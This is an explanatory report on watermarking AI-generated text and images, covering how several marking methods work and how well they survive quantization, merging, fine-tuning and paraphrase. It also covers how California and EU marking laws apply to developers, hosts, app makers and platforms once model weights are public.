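Much of this research builds on a word-list method from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before each new token, the software uses the previous token to pick a random-looking part of the vocabulary as the favoured list. It then adds a small bonus to the score of every token on the list. A bonus of 2 multiplies a favoured token's odds against any token not on the list by about 7.4. Where many words would fit, the model chooses listed tokens more often. But after "Barack" it will still almost always write "Obama", because the bonus is too small to change a near-certain choice.

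The detector does not need the model. It recreates the list for each position in the text and counts how many tokens were on their list:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of favoured tokens and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each list. The numerator is how far G exceeds the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation.

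Suppose a text has 200 tokens and each list covers half the vocabulary. Someone who doesn't know the lists will use about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 130 favoured tokens has a z of 4.2, while one with 108 has a z of 1.1. If the detector flags every text with a z above 4, it will wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. It will flag the text with 130 favoured tokens but not the one with 108, because about one in eight unmarked texts would have at least that many by chance.

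Whoever runs the detector can choose a lower threshold, which catches more marked texts but also flags more human ones. Researchers therefore report the detection rate (the share of marked texts caught) at a fixed false-positive rate. In the example, a text needs 112 favoured tokens to be flagged at a 5% false-positive rate and 117 at a 1% rate. The actual false-positive rates would be slightly higher, since *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z formula gives more false positives in practice than in theory.

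Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta, using 200-token texts and a detection threshold of 4. The detector caught 98.4% of marked texts. Most of the texts it missed were predictable, such as passages the model had memorised. Computer code is also hard to mark because it is predictable.

The score also depends on the length of the text. If 65% of the tokens are favoured, a 200-token text scores 4.2 but a 50-token text only 2.1. Pooling texts raises the score. Twenty 200-token texts with 108 favoured tokens each would together score 5.1, so a mark too faint to identify one post could still show that an account's posts came from a marked model.

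### Training the mark into a language model

The most direct way to put this watermark into the weights is distillation. The developer runs the original model with the word lists, then trains a copy to imitate the result. The copy favours the listed words without being given the lists, so the same detector works on its output. But the copy learns the lists imperfectly, especially if they depend on more than one previous token.

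GaussMark, from Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, has no word lists. The developer adds small random numbers to some of the model's weights, typically in one layer, and keeps those numbers as the secret key. To check a text, the detector uses the original model to calculate how those weights would have to change to make the text more likely. If the marked model wrote the text, these changes tend to point in the same direction as the key:

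z = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖)

Here ξ is the key, σ is the standard deviation of its random numbers, and g is the list of calculated changes. For any text written independently of the key, z follows the standard normal distribution exactly, so a threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false positives, whoever wrote it. Larger random numbers make the mark easier to detect but make the writing worse.

*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) improves this trade-off by starting with smaller random numbers and then training the model by reinforcement learning. The training rewards the model for writing texts with a high GaussMark z and penalizes it for moving away from human writing. On Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, this raised the detection rate from 79% to 96% at 1% false positives. Text quality also improved slightly. Perplexity, which measures how surprising another model finds the text and is usually better when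 lower, was 4.92 without a mark, 5.16 with GaussMark and 5.04 with MarkTune.

OpenMark returns to favoured words but does not fix them in advance. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, train a small scoring network alongside the language model. The network scores each possible next token based on the ten words before it. The language model learns to follow these scores, and the network learns to give scores that the language model can follow. The detector averages the scores of a text's tokens. Training also simulates the kind of weight changes that would erase the mark, which makes the mark less sensitive to them.

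On Llama 3 8B, OpenMark's detection rate was 92% at a 1% false positive rate. Perplexity rose from 3.6 to 4.2, compared with 4.9 for a distilled word list, and accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by at most 0.43 percentage points.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes only the model's last layer, which converts its internal state into a score for each token. The numbers added to this layer group passages with similar meanings, select a word list for each group and raise the scores of the words on that list. A paraphrase tends to select the same list as the original text, so rewording does less damage to the mark. The detector compares how likely the text is under the marked model and under the unmarked one.

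On Llama 2 7B, OpenStamp detected at least 99% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate, with no significant loss in the model's accuracy on three benchmarks. Its detector, unlike GaussMark's, has no formal guarantee on false positives, because the typical score of an unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it. A threshold set on news articles might therefore wrongly flag more student essays than expected.

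The models in these tests were small, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion.

### Marks in image decoders

Many image generators compose a picture in a compressed form, which a part of the model called the decoder then expands into pixels. Stable Signature, a method that researchers at Meta and Inria published in 2023, trains the decoder to hide the same 48-bit message in every picture. A separate network reads the message back. The model normally produces marked pictures whatever users ask for.

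The word-list formula works here too. An unmarked picture should match about 24 of the 48 bits by chance. A picture that matches 41 has a z-score of 4.9, and an unmarked picture would match at least 41 about 3 times in 10 million.

The mark should survive in pictures made with the LoRA files hobbyists use, because these files usually change the part of the model that composes the picture and leave the decoder alone. But the mark is lost if people use an unmarked decoder instead, and the one for Stable Diffusion 1, for example, has been public for years.

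Some image models instead build a picture from a sequence of tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence, and developers can adapt the word-list method to them. Xue and colleagues detected a mark of this kind 90% of the time on an unmodified model, with a 1% false positive rate. A standard measure of image quality worsened by 4.6%.

A mark in the weights cannot carry everything California requires. A decoder that hides the same message in every picture can identify the developer and model version, but only the surrounding software can add the time of creation.

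### Ordinary changes to a model

Most people who alter a downloaded model are not trying to remove a mark. They may quantize it, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper graphics card. They may merge it with another model by averaging the two sets of weights, or fine-tune it on their own data.

The table gives detection rates before and after such changes. The figures for the distilled word list and GaussMark come from tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, and the rest come from the papers that introduced each method. The models were fine-tuned on mathematics in the first four rows, on web text with LoRA in the MarkTune row, and on instructions in the OpenStamp row.

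| Method and model | False-positive rate | Unmodified | 8-bit quantization | Equal merge with unmarked original | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled word list, Llama 2 7B | 5% | 99% | 99% | 50% | 55% after 2,500 steps |
| GaussMark, Llama 2 7B | 5% | 99% | 96% | 68% | 66% after 2,500 steps |
| OpenMark, Llama 3 8B | 5% | 99% | 93% | 57% | 37% after 1,500 steps |
| OpenMark, Llama 3 8B | 1% | 92% | 77% | 28% | 17% after 1,500 steps |
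| MarkTune, Qwen3-4B | 1% | 96% | 75% | 58% | 73% after 1,500 steps |
| OpenStamp, Llama 2 7B | 1% | 100% | 100% | – | 100% on news, 70% on answers to instructions |

Quantization usually does little harm to a mark, because it is designed to keep the model's behaviour almost the same. Merging and fine-tuning do much more harm. At a 5% false-positive rate, OpenMark detected 70% of marked texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics and 37% after 1,500. The best earlier methods in the same test detected 48% and 23%.

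A detector at that level also flags many human texts by mistake. Suppose 300 of 1,000 texts come from the OpenMark model after 1,500 steps and people wrote the other 700. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector flags 111 of the model's texts and 35 of the human ones, so about a quarter of its flags are wrong. At a 1% rate, about one flag in eight is wrong, but the detector catches only 51 of the model's 300 texts.

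The tests differ too much for the rows to be read as a ranking. For example, the distilled word list had a detection rate of 55% after 2,500 steps in the test by Gloaguen and colleagues, but only 23% after 1,500 steps in the test by Xue and colleagues.

The result also depends heavily on what the altered model writes. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned marked models to follow instructions, a routine step in making a chatbot. The distilled word list was still detected 95% of the time when the model continued news articles, but only 9% of the time when it answered instructions. A developer could truthfully report the 95% figure for a chatbot whose answers rarely carry a detectable mark.

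*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for Llama 3.1 8B. At a 1% false positive rate, fine-tuning on German or mathematics cut the watermark detection rate from about 98% to between 15% and 25% in the fine-tuned domain, and to between 28% and 40% in other domains.

The paper focuses mainly on merging, since people have shared more than 40,000 merged language models on Hugging Face. Merging a model marked with GaussMark equally with its unmarked original cut the detection rate from about 89% to 34%. The paper's own method simulates a merge at every step of training and rewards the model for staying marked. With one common way of merging, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points over ordinary distillation. Merging two fine-tuned versions of the same marked model even recovered some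 of the mark that fine-tuning had destroyed, making the result easier to detect than either version alone.

Longer training on marked text also helps the mark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on about 9 billion marked tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detection rate at 5% false positives was 91%, compared with 66% for the usual amount. A long run of fine-tuning on general web text still weakened the mark considerably, and training a large modern model on that much marked text would be expensive.

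### Deliberate removal

A deliberate attempt to remove a mark can look just like ordinary use. Zhao and colleagues describe their fine-tuning on web text as an attack, while Gloaguen and colleagues list the same kind of training among common modifications. In Zhao and colleagues' test, MarkTune's detection rate fell from 96% to 73%. Heavier fine-tuning, which changed all the weights, reduced the detection rate to 22% for the distilled word list and 29% for GaussMark, even at the more lenient false-positive rate of 5%. A law therefore cannot easily require a mark to survive normal adaptation but excuse its loss to an attacker.

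People can also rewrite a model's output without changing the model. At a 1% false-positive rate, OpenStamp detected 91% of machine-paraphrased texts from Llama 2 7B and 79% from Mistral 7B. MarkTune detected 85% after light paraphrasing but 25% after heavy paraphrasing. OpenMark detected 32% after one rewrite by a capable language model and 17% after three. The paraphrasing differed between studies, so the gaps between methods may be smaller than they appear, but none of the methods reliably survives a thorough rewrite.

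### Forgery and detection keys

Someone might forge a model's mark on harmful text to make its developer look responsible. Gloaguen and colleagues do not consider this a fundamental problem for open models, because anyone can already get the model to write such text with a genuine mark. The mark shows which model wrote the text, but not who used the model or whether the developer would have allowed it.

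Their argument does not cover someone who wants a real photograph to look synthetic. The California committee warned that genuine photographs can pass through a generator and come out marked. This problem is more serious for open-weight models, since no company can refuse the request or notice a suspicious pattern. Platforms should therefore treat a mark on a picture as evidence that a generator has processed the file, not as proof that the scene never happened. Copying a human text through a marked language model should leave a much weaker trace, because the watermark barely affects word choices that are nearly certain.

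Developers also have to decide who can detect the mark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe public and secret versions of the word-list method. A public method lets any platform check texts on its own computers, but it also lets forgers and evaders check whether their attempts worked. Keeping the key secret makes forgery and evasion harder, but everyone then depends on the developer to answer queries, and detection may end if the developer loses the key or goes out of business.

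A developer who releases open weights often has to keep more than a key secret. OpenStamp's original last layer must stay private, because the difference between it and the published layer is the mark. Bakshi and colleagues therefore say that the method does not work for models whose original weights are already public. GaussMark has the same limitation, since its marked weights are the original ones plus the key. Marking a new copy of a public model also achieves little while people can download the unmarked one.

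Secret keys also complicate the duty to let the public check for marks, because the developer would have to run a checking service or trust someone else with the key. *WaterJudge* (2024) suggests that models with the same vocabulary of tokens could share one watermarking convention, so that one detector would work for all of them. This would be convenient for platforms and small developers, but one leaked key would compromise the watermarks of every model in the scheme.

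Regulators may be able to check a model for a watermark without having the key. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes a statistical test for the shifting word preferences typical of a word-list watermark. The test works only where the model's next word is uncertain, and some ordinary word preferences look just like a watermark. A positive result could support an investigation, but by itself it would be weak evidence for a fine.

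### What it costs a small developer

Computing power is a minor expense for models of the size tested so far. Scharff and colleagues needed about 16 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to distil a word list into an 8-billion-parameter model, and about 48 to make it resistant to merging. MarkTune took about 32 GPU-hours for Qwen3-4B and 54 for Llama 2 7B. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the longest of these runs costs about $160. GaussMark needs no training, though choosing which weights to change took Zhao and colleagues about an hour on one GPU.

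These costs rise with the size of the model, but so does the cost of training it. Expertise is probably the larger obstacle. Someone has to choose the method and its strength, confirm that the model still works well, and keep the key and the original weights safe for years. Bakshi and colleagues have published their code and four marked models, which reduces the expertise needed.

Detection is a continuing expense. A word-list detector only counts tokens, so it runs on an ordinary computer, but GaussMark, MarkTune and OpenStamp need the original language model to check each text. MarkTune's detector took only 27 milliseconds per text on a data-centre GPU, but the developer has to keep such a machine available. A funded start-up can manage this expense, but it is disproportionate for a volunteer.

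### What the law can reasonably demand

The EU and California both require durable marks only as far as is technically feasible. For an open-weight release, feasibility depends mainly on the type of content.

For text, the evidence supports at most a duty to ensure that a released model's output can be detected in passages of about 150 words or more, including after quantization. Even this would be ambitious, because the methods are still research projects and the European Commission does not expect providers to use experimental techniques. No tested method reliably meets a requirement to survive fine-tuning or merging. The EU duty already leaves out source code, which is especially hard to mark. For now, the duty to mark text works better for companies that run a model on their own servers, because they control how the software chooses each word.

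Regulators can ask more of new image models. If a model has a separate decoder, its developer can train a mark into the decoder before release and keep the unmarked version private. The developer can also ship the accompanying program with metadata and a watermark switched on. Regulators could reasonably require people who publish LoRA files to leave these marks in place, but not to invent their own. Requiring the mark to withstand someone determined to remove it would go too far, as would requiring developers to add marks to models that are already public.

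The same approach could work for audio and video models that have a decoder. However, the durability tests by Gloaguen, Scharff, Xue, Zhao, Bakshi and their colleagues concern text, so they cannot justify a survival standard for audio or video. It is reasonable to require marking in the software that developers ship with these models, but marks in the weights should stay voluntary until comparable tests exist for audio and video.

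For any type of content, a regulator could require developers who claim a durable mark to publish results from a common test. The test would set the false-positive rate, the length of the samples and a short list of ordinary changes, and it would measure detection on the kind of output people use the model to produce. A chatbot developer would then have to report the 9% detection rate as well as the 95% rate.

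## Whom a regulator can reach once weights are public

If a website's image generator stops marking its pictures, a regulator can order the company that runs it to restore the marks, and every user gets the fix once the company updates its servers. When a model is published, no central update can fix every copy, because people who have downloaded it keep a working file whatever its developer or a court later decides.

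In August 2024, the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image model, from its Hugging Face page. Other people still had the file, and a copy soon appeared on the same site.

Regulators also have much less information. A company's servers can log each request, but nobody else sees what a person generates offline. Someone who uploads a modified model may need only an email address, and may live in a country that ignores Californian and European orders. Investigators may also be unable to tell which model made an unmarked picture. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, told Mantzarlis that victims of fake nudes have found virtually no legal recourse, partly because it is almost impossible to determine which website generated the images (*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026).

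Both marking laws formally apply to foreign developers, and the AI Act does so explicitly (text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). But a foreign provider of an ordinary image generator does not have to appoint a representative in the EU, so a regulator may have nobody there to contact or fine.

### Tracing a modified model to its base

An investigator who has the modified model's file can learn much more than one who has only a picture, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Suppose the investigator compares a million weights in one model with the corresponding million in another. If two developers trained the models separately, the correlation should be close to zero, typically within about 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001. If one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, and the changes are random and a tenth as large as the original weights,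 the correlation is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995, which is too high to plausibly be a coincidence.

The modifier can hide this similarity by reordering the model's internal units, which scrambles the list of weights without changing the output. The investigator then has to match up the units before comparing the weights. In 2025, researchers at Stanford tested 21 open-weight language models and correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible. They also developed a test that matches the models' internal activity and still works after someone has disguised the weights.

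If the model runs on someone else's server, the investigator can only send it prompts and compare its answers with those of a suspected base model. Another method from 2025, which does this for language models, found 80–90% of the derived models in its tests, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derived. That is accurate enough to justify asking a company for documents, but not to justify a fine without other evidence.

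Comparing weights should work for image models too. LoRA files are even easier to trace, since uploaders usually name the base model so that others can use the file. These methods can also expose an app company that falsely claims to have trained its own model, but they cannot identify the person who modified a model.

### The original developer

The original developer is usually easy to find because it published the model under its own name. But once someone else has removed the mark from a copy, the developer can do little except contact that person and the authorities.

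Under SB 1000, in the text published by CalMatters, a developer that licenses its system must tell the licensee about the law's requirements. If the developer learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to either terminate that licensee's authorisation or send a notice. A licensee that receives a notice must bring the system back into compliance or stop using and offering it, including any copies, and must report back within 96 hours. Up to seven days can therefore pass between the developer's discovery and the licensee's deadline to reply. If the licensee does not reply, or replies that it has done neither, the developer must inform the attorney general.

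Developers do not have to monitor licensees, so a developer that never checks may never have anything to report. But anyone can send the developer a link to the modified model and some unmarked test pictures, and it could then hardly deny knowing about the modification. The law does not define "identifiable". An account with a false name might count if the developer can message it, but a court could also require a real identity.

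The option of sending a notice was added late. California's original law required developers to revoke the contract of a licensee that disabled marking. The June 2026 draft of SB 1000 still required termination, though the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), described the new wording as compatible with common licensing practices.

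GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs disagreed later that month. They argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable so that people can safely build on each other's work. They wanted developers only to document best practices for downstream users, and added that people who modify and deploy a system already have their own legal duties.

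Kühn (2026) replied in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, written for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free-software licences. Kühn argued that permissive licences such as MIT let distributors add their own terms, which could include one on marking. The GPL, a licence that requires modified versions to stay free, already terminates for anyone who breaks it. It also forbids people to pass the software on if another legal obligation stops them from meeting its terms. Kühn thought the dispute was moot because none of the widely used generative systems is really free software.

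Someone replying to the Software Freedom Conservancy on social media pointed out a problem with this defence. Open-source licences permit modification, so a person who removes the mark has not broken the licence, and a developer that terminated it would itself be in breach. The objection is strong for models that are already public. The Apache licence, for example, is expressly irrevocable, and a new term would not bind people who received the model under the old ones. For future releases, Kühn is right that a developer can write a marking condition into the licence. But that condition would restrict modification, so the developer could lose the EU's exemption for free and open-source models.

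The final law avoids most of this conflict because a developer can send a notice without changing its licence. A notice may also be more effective than termination. The June draft required a terminated licensee to stop using the system, but the final text imposes that duty only on a licensee that has received a notice. A developer that terminates the licence instead would have to enforce it itself, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights.

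WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people preserve video evidence, had asked the legislature to keep mandatory licence termination. It called termination the only tool against a licensee who removes the marks, and noted that the GPL works much the same way. But terminating a licence doesn't disable a downloaded file. Either measure could put pressure on a company with customers and a bank account, but an anonymous uploader can ignore both.

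### Hosting platforms in California

A few large sites distribute many modified models, so hosts are a more practical target than individual uploaders. From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), or AB 853, forbids hosting platforms to "knowingly make available" a generative system that does not place the disclosures required by state law.

If California had kept its user threshold, this rule would have applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, an August 2026 blog post on the bill, estimates that perhaps a dozen companies had such systems. Now the rule could apply to almost any image, video or audio model on a site like Hugging Face, including old ones that their developers no longer maintain.

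The badly drafted definition of a host appears to cover any site or app from which Californians can download a generative system's code or weights, but the sentence is missing an "of" and leaves unclear what "by a resident of the state" refers to. The definition sets no minimum size, so it covers a university's mirror site or a developer's own download page as well as GitHub and Civitai. An app store may even count as a host if it offers a phone app that contains an image model, but not if the app only sends requests to a server.

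California's law is also unclear about which systems a host may not offer. It requires marks only in images, video and audio, but read literally, its ban on offering a system that "does not place disclosures" also covers text-only models. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would forbid hosts to offer models whose output needs no mark. Image models for which marking is not technically feasible are a harder case. Their developers may be complying with the law even though the output has no mark, and a host cannot easily check a claim that marking was impossible.

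### What a host has to know

AB 853 does not define "knowingly". In California's criminal code, the word requires knowledge of the facts but not of the law, and a court might apply the same standard here. A host would then break the rule if it knew that a model did not mark its pictures, even if it had never heard of AB 853. The clearest case would be a host that keeps offering a model after receiving convincing test results. A model page that advertises "watermark removed" would be weaker evidence, because the host's staff may not have read it.

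This rule gives hosts a reason not to test models, since a negative result would give them the knowledge that makes them liable. A court might treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but deliberate ignorance is harder to prove than a complaint the host received and ignored. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* predicts that hosts' lawyers will respond with filters, blocks on Californian visitors or a requirement that uploaders vouch for their models. Requiring a declaration is easy for the host, but an uploader who deliberately removed a mark can lie about it.

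A large host could afford to generate test pictures. Testing 100,000 image models for two minutes each would take about 3,300 GPU-hours and cost about $10,000 at $3 an hour. Detecting the watermarks would be harder because some detectors are secret. The developer may also rely on accompanying software, rather than the weights, to add the mark. A host would therefore have to test each model with its intended software, and users could still run it with other software.

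The penalties for hosts are uncertain. A host owes $5,000 per violation, as a developer does, but the clause that counts every day as a new violation covers only developers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and other recording devices. AB 853 created the hosts' duty and added platforms and device makers to that clause, but left hosts out without explanation. The omission may be an oversight, or the legislature may have wanted to limit the total. If each model counted separately and penalties grew daily, a host that knowingly offered 1,000 unmarked models for a year could owe $1.8 billion.

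Without the daily clause, the total depends on what a court counts as one violation. The same host owes $5 million if the court counts each model, but $5,000 if it treats the whole practice as one violation. Hosts may also argue that Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from much liability for other people's content, protects them entirely. Even so, a large host with an American office will probably remove a model after a credible complaint, because keeping one unmarked variant is rarely worth a lawsuit.

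### Hosts under EU law

The EU's marking duty does not apply to a site that only offers other people's models for download, though a site that also runs them for visitors might count as a provider.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, can make a host liable for illegal content if it knows about the content and does not act quickly to remove it. The Act also requires hosts to accept complaints about illegal content, but forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor. A company's open-source image program that unlawfully lacks marking could plausibly count as illegal content. Bare weights would not count merely because they lack marking, since the marking duty does not apply to them.

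From January 2027, if someone uploads an image model's weights without the original mark and a researcher reports it to the host, California would probably require the host to remove the model. In the EU, the missing mark alone would give the host no reason to remove it. A large site that wants one policy worldwide may follow the Californian rule everywhere, so California could have some influence on what Europeans can download.

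### App makers, app stores and payment firms

The company that turns a model into an app is the best target for a marking duty. It has that duty under both laws, and its app usually depends on a web address, a payment account and often an app store. An official can subscribe, generate 50 pictures and look for marks without knowing which model the app uses or who removed the mark from that model.

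A small or foreign app maker that ignores letters still depends on other companies, which have more to lose. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports that Chiu sent the two companies cease-and-desist letters in July 2026 about 13 apps for making fake nudes. Eight were in Apple's store and five in Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). The letters were not court orders, despite the wording of Tate's headline.

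Payment companies can influence hosts as well as apps. Civitai's card processor stopped serving it in May 2025, and that month the site banned models of real people. This pressure worked faster than most lawsuits, but a payment company can also cut off a lawful business, which may have no court to appeal to. Payment companies also have no influence over people who share models for free, and many of the models that Civitai banned seem to have reappeared on Hugging Face.

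Neither California's marking law nor Article 50 requires a payment firm to do anything about a customer that doesn't mark its output. Payment firms could still help investigators identify the operator, because a payment account is usually linked to someone's name and bank details.

### Online platforms and users

AB 853 requires large platforms to show users whether provenance data is available, which AI system or camera made the content, and whether it has a digital signature. From January 2027, they must also let people inspect the data and must not knowingly strip it, where technically feasible. The duty covers only data that follows a widely adopted standard, so a platform does not have to look for a private watermark in a model's weights or decide whether an unmarked picture is synthetic.

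A mark that complies with the law may still be lost before the picture reaches the platform. WITNESS explains that Content Credentials, the C2PA form of signed metadata, are tied to a file's exact bytes, so cropping the picture breaks them. WITNESS reviewed files on major platforms and found that this was one of the most common ways they lost provenance. It wanted generative systems that crop or resize a marked picture to issue a new credential linked to the original. The final law did not adopt this proposal, which would not have covered ordinary photo editors.

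California's next step is to have real pictures marked as well. As far as is technically feasible, cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must let users embed a record of origin in each recording, and must embed it by default. If enough news photographs carry these credentials, viewers will be able to check a real one without relying on the makers of fakes to label them. Older cameras will stay in use for many years, and during that time a missing credential will not make a picture suspicious.

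A person who generates a picture has no duty to mark it under California's law, or under the EU's if the use is purely private. Police and victims have to rely on other laws, such as those against fraud, defamation or fake intimate images. A platform's account records may lead them to the person who posted a picture, which is often more useful than knowing which model made it.

### What enforcement has achieved

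San Francisco's lawsuit against nudification sites is the best test so far of what a public authority can do about small operators. City Attorney David Chiu sued the operators of 16 sites in August 2024 under laws against deepfake pornography and unfair competition, among others. His office did not yet know who owned many of the sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). Many were run from overseas, and GZERO Media's *San Francisco tackles nonconsensual deepfakes* places targeted companies in the United Kingdom and Estonia. ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites* reports that investigators identified operators partly by contacting firms that provided the sites with search or payment services.

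The first judgment came in June 2025, when Briver LLC, which the city accused of operating two of the websites, agreed to a permanent injunction and a $100,000 penalty, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). By February 2026, the city had served papers on eight defendants, two of whom had settled. Chiu told Mantzarlis that he expected default judgments, which a court can grant when a defendant does not respond, against at least three others. Eleven sites had shut down, at least in California.

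These results show that a city can find and stop some anonymous operators, but getting this far took 18 months. A site closed to Californians may still serve everyone else, and a default judgment against a foreign company is hard to collect if the company has no American assets. Closing a site also doesn't remove the open model it used, so someone else can build another site with that model.

Seizing a web address can be quicker because it doesn't require the operator's cooperation. In June, TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reported that the US Justice Department had taken over addresses that published fake nudes of famous women. In September, the Manhattan district attorney announced the seizure of 12 sites that depicted 1,200 people (Ali, 2026, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*). These sites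 published or sold finished images. Seizing a generator's address stops new pictures only until its operator finds another address, and it doesn't stop people who run a model at home.

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The EU has gone beyond requiring marking for this kind of harm. The AI Act has prohibited systems that create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small firms face the lower of the two, so an app maker with a turnover of €2 million risks a fine of up to €140,000, compared with €60,000 for failing to mark its pictures.

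The ban covers apps built for this purpose and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such images because they lack reasonable, effective safeguards. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* says that providers must take account of foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that they observe or that others report. The ban applies to deployers only if they use a system for the prohibited purpose.

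This standard is hard to meet for open-source image programs, which are not exempt from the Act's prohibitions. A developer can add a filter, but a user can delete it from a downloaded copy, and it is unclear whether such a filter counts as effective. Because the ban concerns AI systems, people who publish only weights may again fall outside it. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The guidelines could settle both questions.

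A ban on nudification apps is easier for investigators to enforce than a duty to mark the apps' output. They can test whether an app makes a nude image from a volunteer's photograph, and the operator cannot escape liability by adding an invisible mark. But a ban works only for tools with an obviously harmful use. A generator that makes convincing pictures of floods has too many legitimate uses to ban.

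### Enforcement of the marking duties so far

No authority appears to have announced a case under either law's marking duties by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about whether the duties work, because California's wider duty is about two months old and the EU's grace period for existing systems has only just ended. SB 1000 also ended any earlier California lawsuit over conduct that the amended law no longer forbids, such as not offering a visible label.

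California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has concentrated on other AI problems. In September he subpoenaed OpenAI over security incidents while continuing to monitor the industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the company, alleging that it had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). That case may leave his office little time to pursue hobbyists who remove watermarks, and San Francisco's record suggests that a city attorney may act first.

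### One fake picture, from release to platform

Suppose that in February 2027 a company releases an image model under the Apache licence. It publishes the weights with a program that runs them, and has trained a watermark into the model's decoder. An anonymous user replaces the decoder with one that adds no watermark and uploads the complete modified model to a hosting site, without a program to run it. A small firm builds a paid app on this variant and does not mark the images it produces. One of the firm's customers makes a realistic picture of a fire at a chemical plant and posts it on a large social network, where thousands of people share it.

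| Party | EU marking duty | California marking law | What an investigator could prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Must mark the program's output | Must mark where feasible and inform licensees | That the original release marks its pictures |
| Anonymous uploader | Probably none, since the upload contains only weights | Must mark where feasible | That the variant came from the original model and lacks its mark, but perhaps not who uploaded it |
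| Hosting site | None | Must not knowingly offer the variant | What the site knew, if someone had complained |
| App firm | Must mark | Must mark | That its pictures have no marks, by using the app |
| Customer | None if the use is private | None | Who posted the picture, if the account records are accurate |
| Social network | None, though the EU encourages it to preserve marks | Must read and show standard provenance data | That this picture has none to show |

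The developer has complied so far. If someone sends it a link to the variant and the uploader is identifiable, California's 72-hour deadline applies. The Apache licence is irrevocable, so the developer should send the uploader a notice through the hosting site. An uploader who ignores the notice has broken California's law, and the developer must tell the attorney general. A subpoena to the host might then produce an email address and a record of an internet connection in another country.

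The developer's duty towards the app firm is less clear. The licensee rule applies when a licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, but the firm may have used the variant as it found it. This hardly matters in practice, because the firm has its own marking duty, which applies under both laws no matter who removed the watermark.

An authority could prove its case against the firm in an afternoon by making new test pictures with the app, without having to show that the app made the picture of the fire. Proving that would be much harder unless the firm had kept copies of its customers' pictures, which neither marking duty requires, or the customer still had the original file. If the app produced unmarked pictures for 60 days, the firm could owe California $300,000. With an annual turnover of €400,000, it would face a maximum EU fine of €12,000.

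If the customer had instead downloaded the variant and run it at home, there would be no app firm to sue. California could still act against a host that kept the variant online after a complaint. In the EU, the only person who might have broken the marking duty is whoever wrote the software that runs the model. Removing the variant from the host would make it harder to find but would not affect the copies people already had.

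Leaving the watermark in the variant might not have helped viewers either. The developer's detector could have found it, but the social network is only required to read provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. The network would have shown a visible notice on the picture only if the app firm had also attached standard metadata and that metadata was still in the file when the customer uploaded it.
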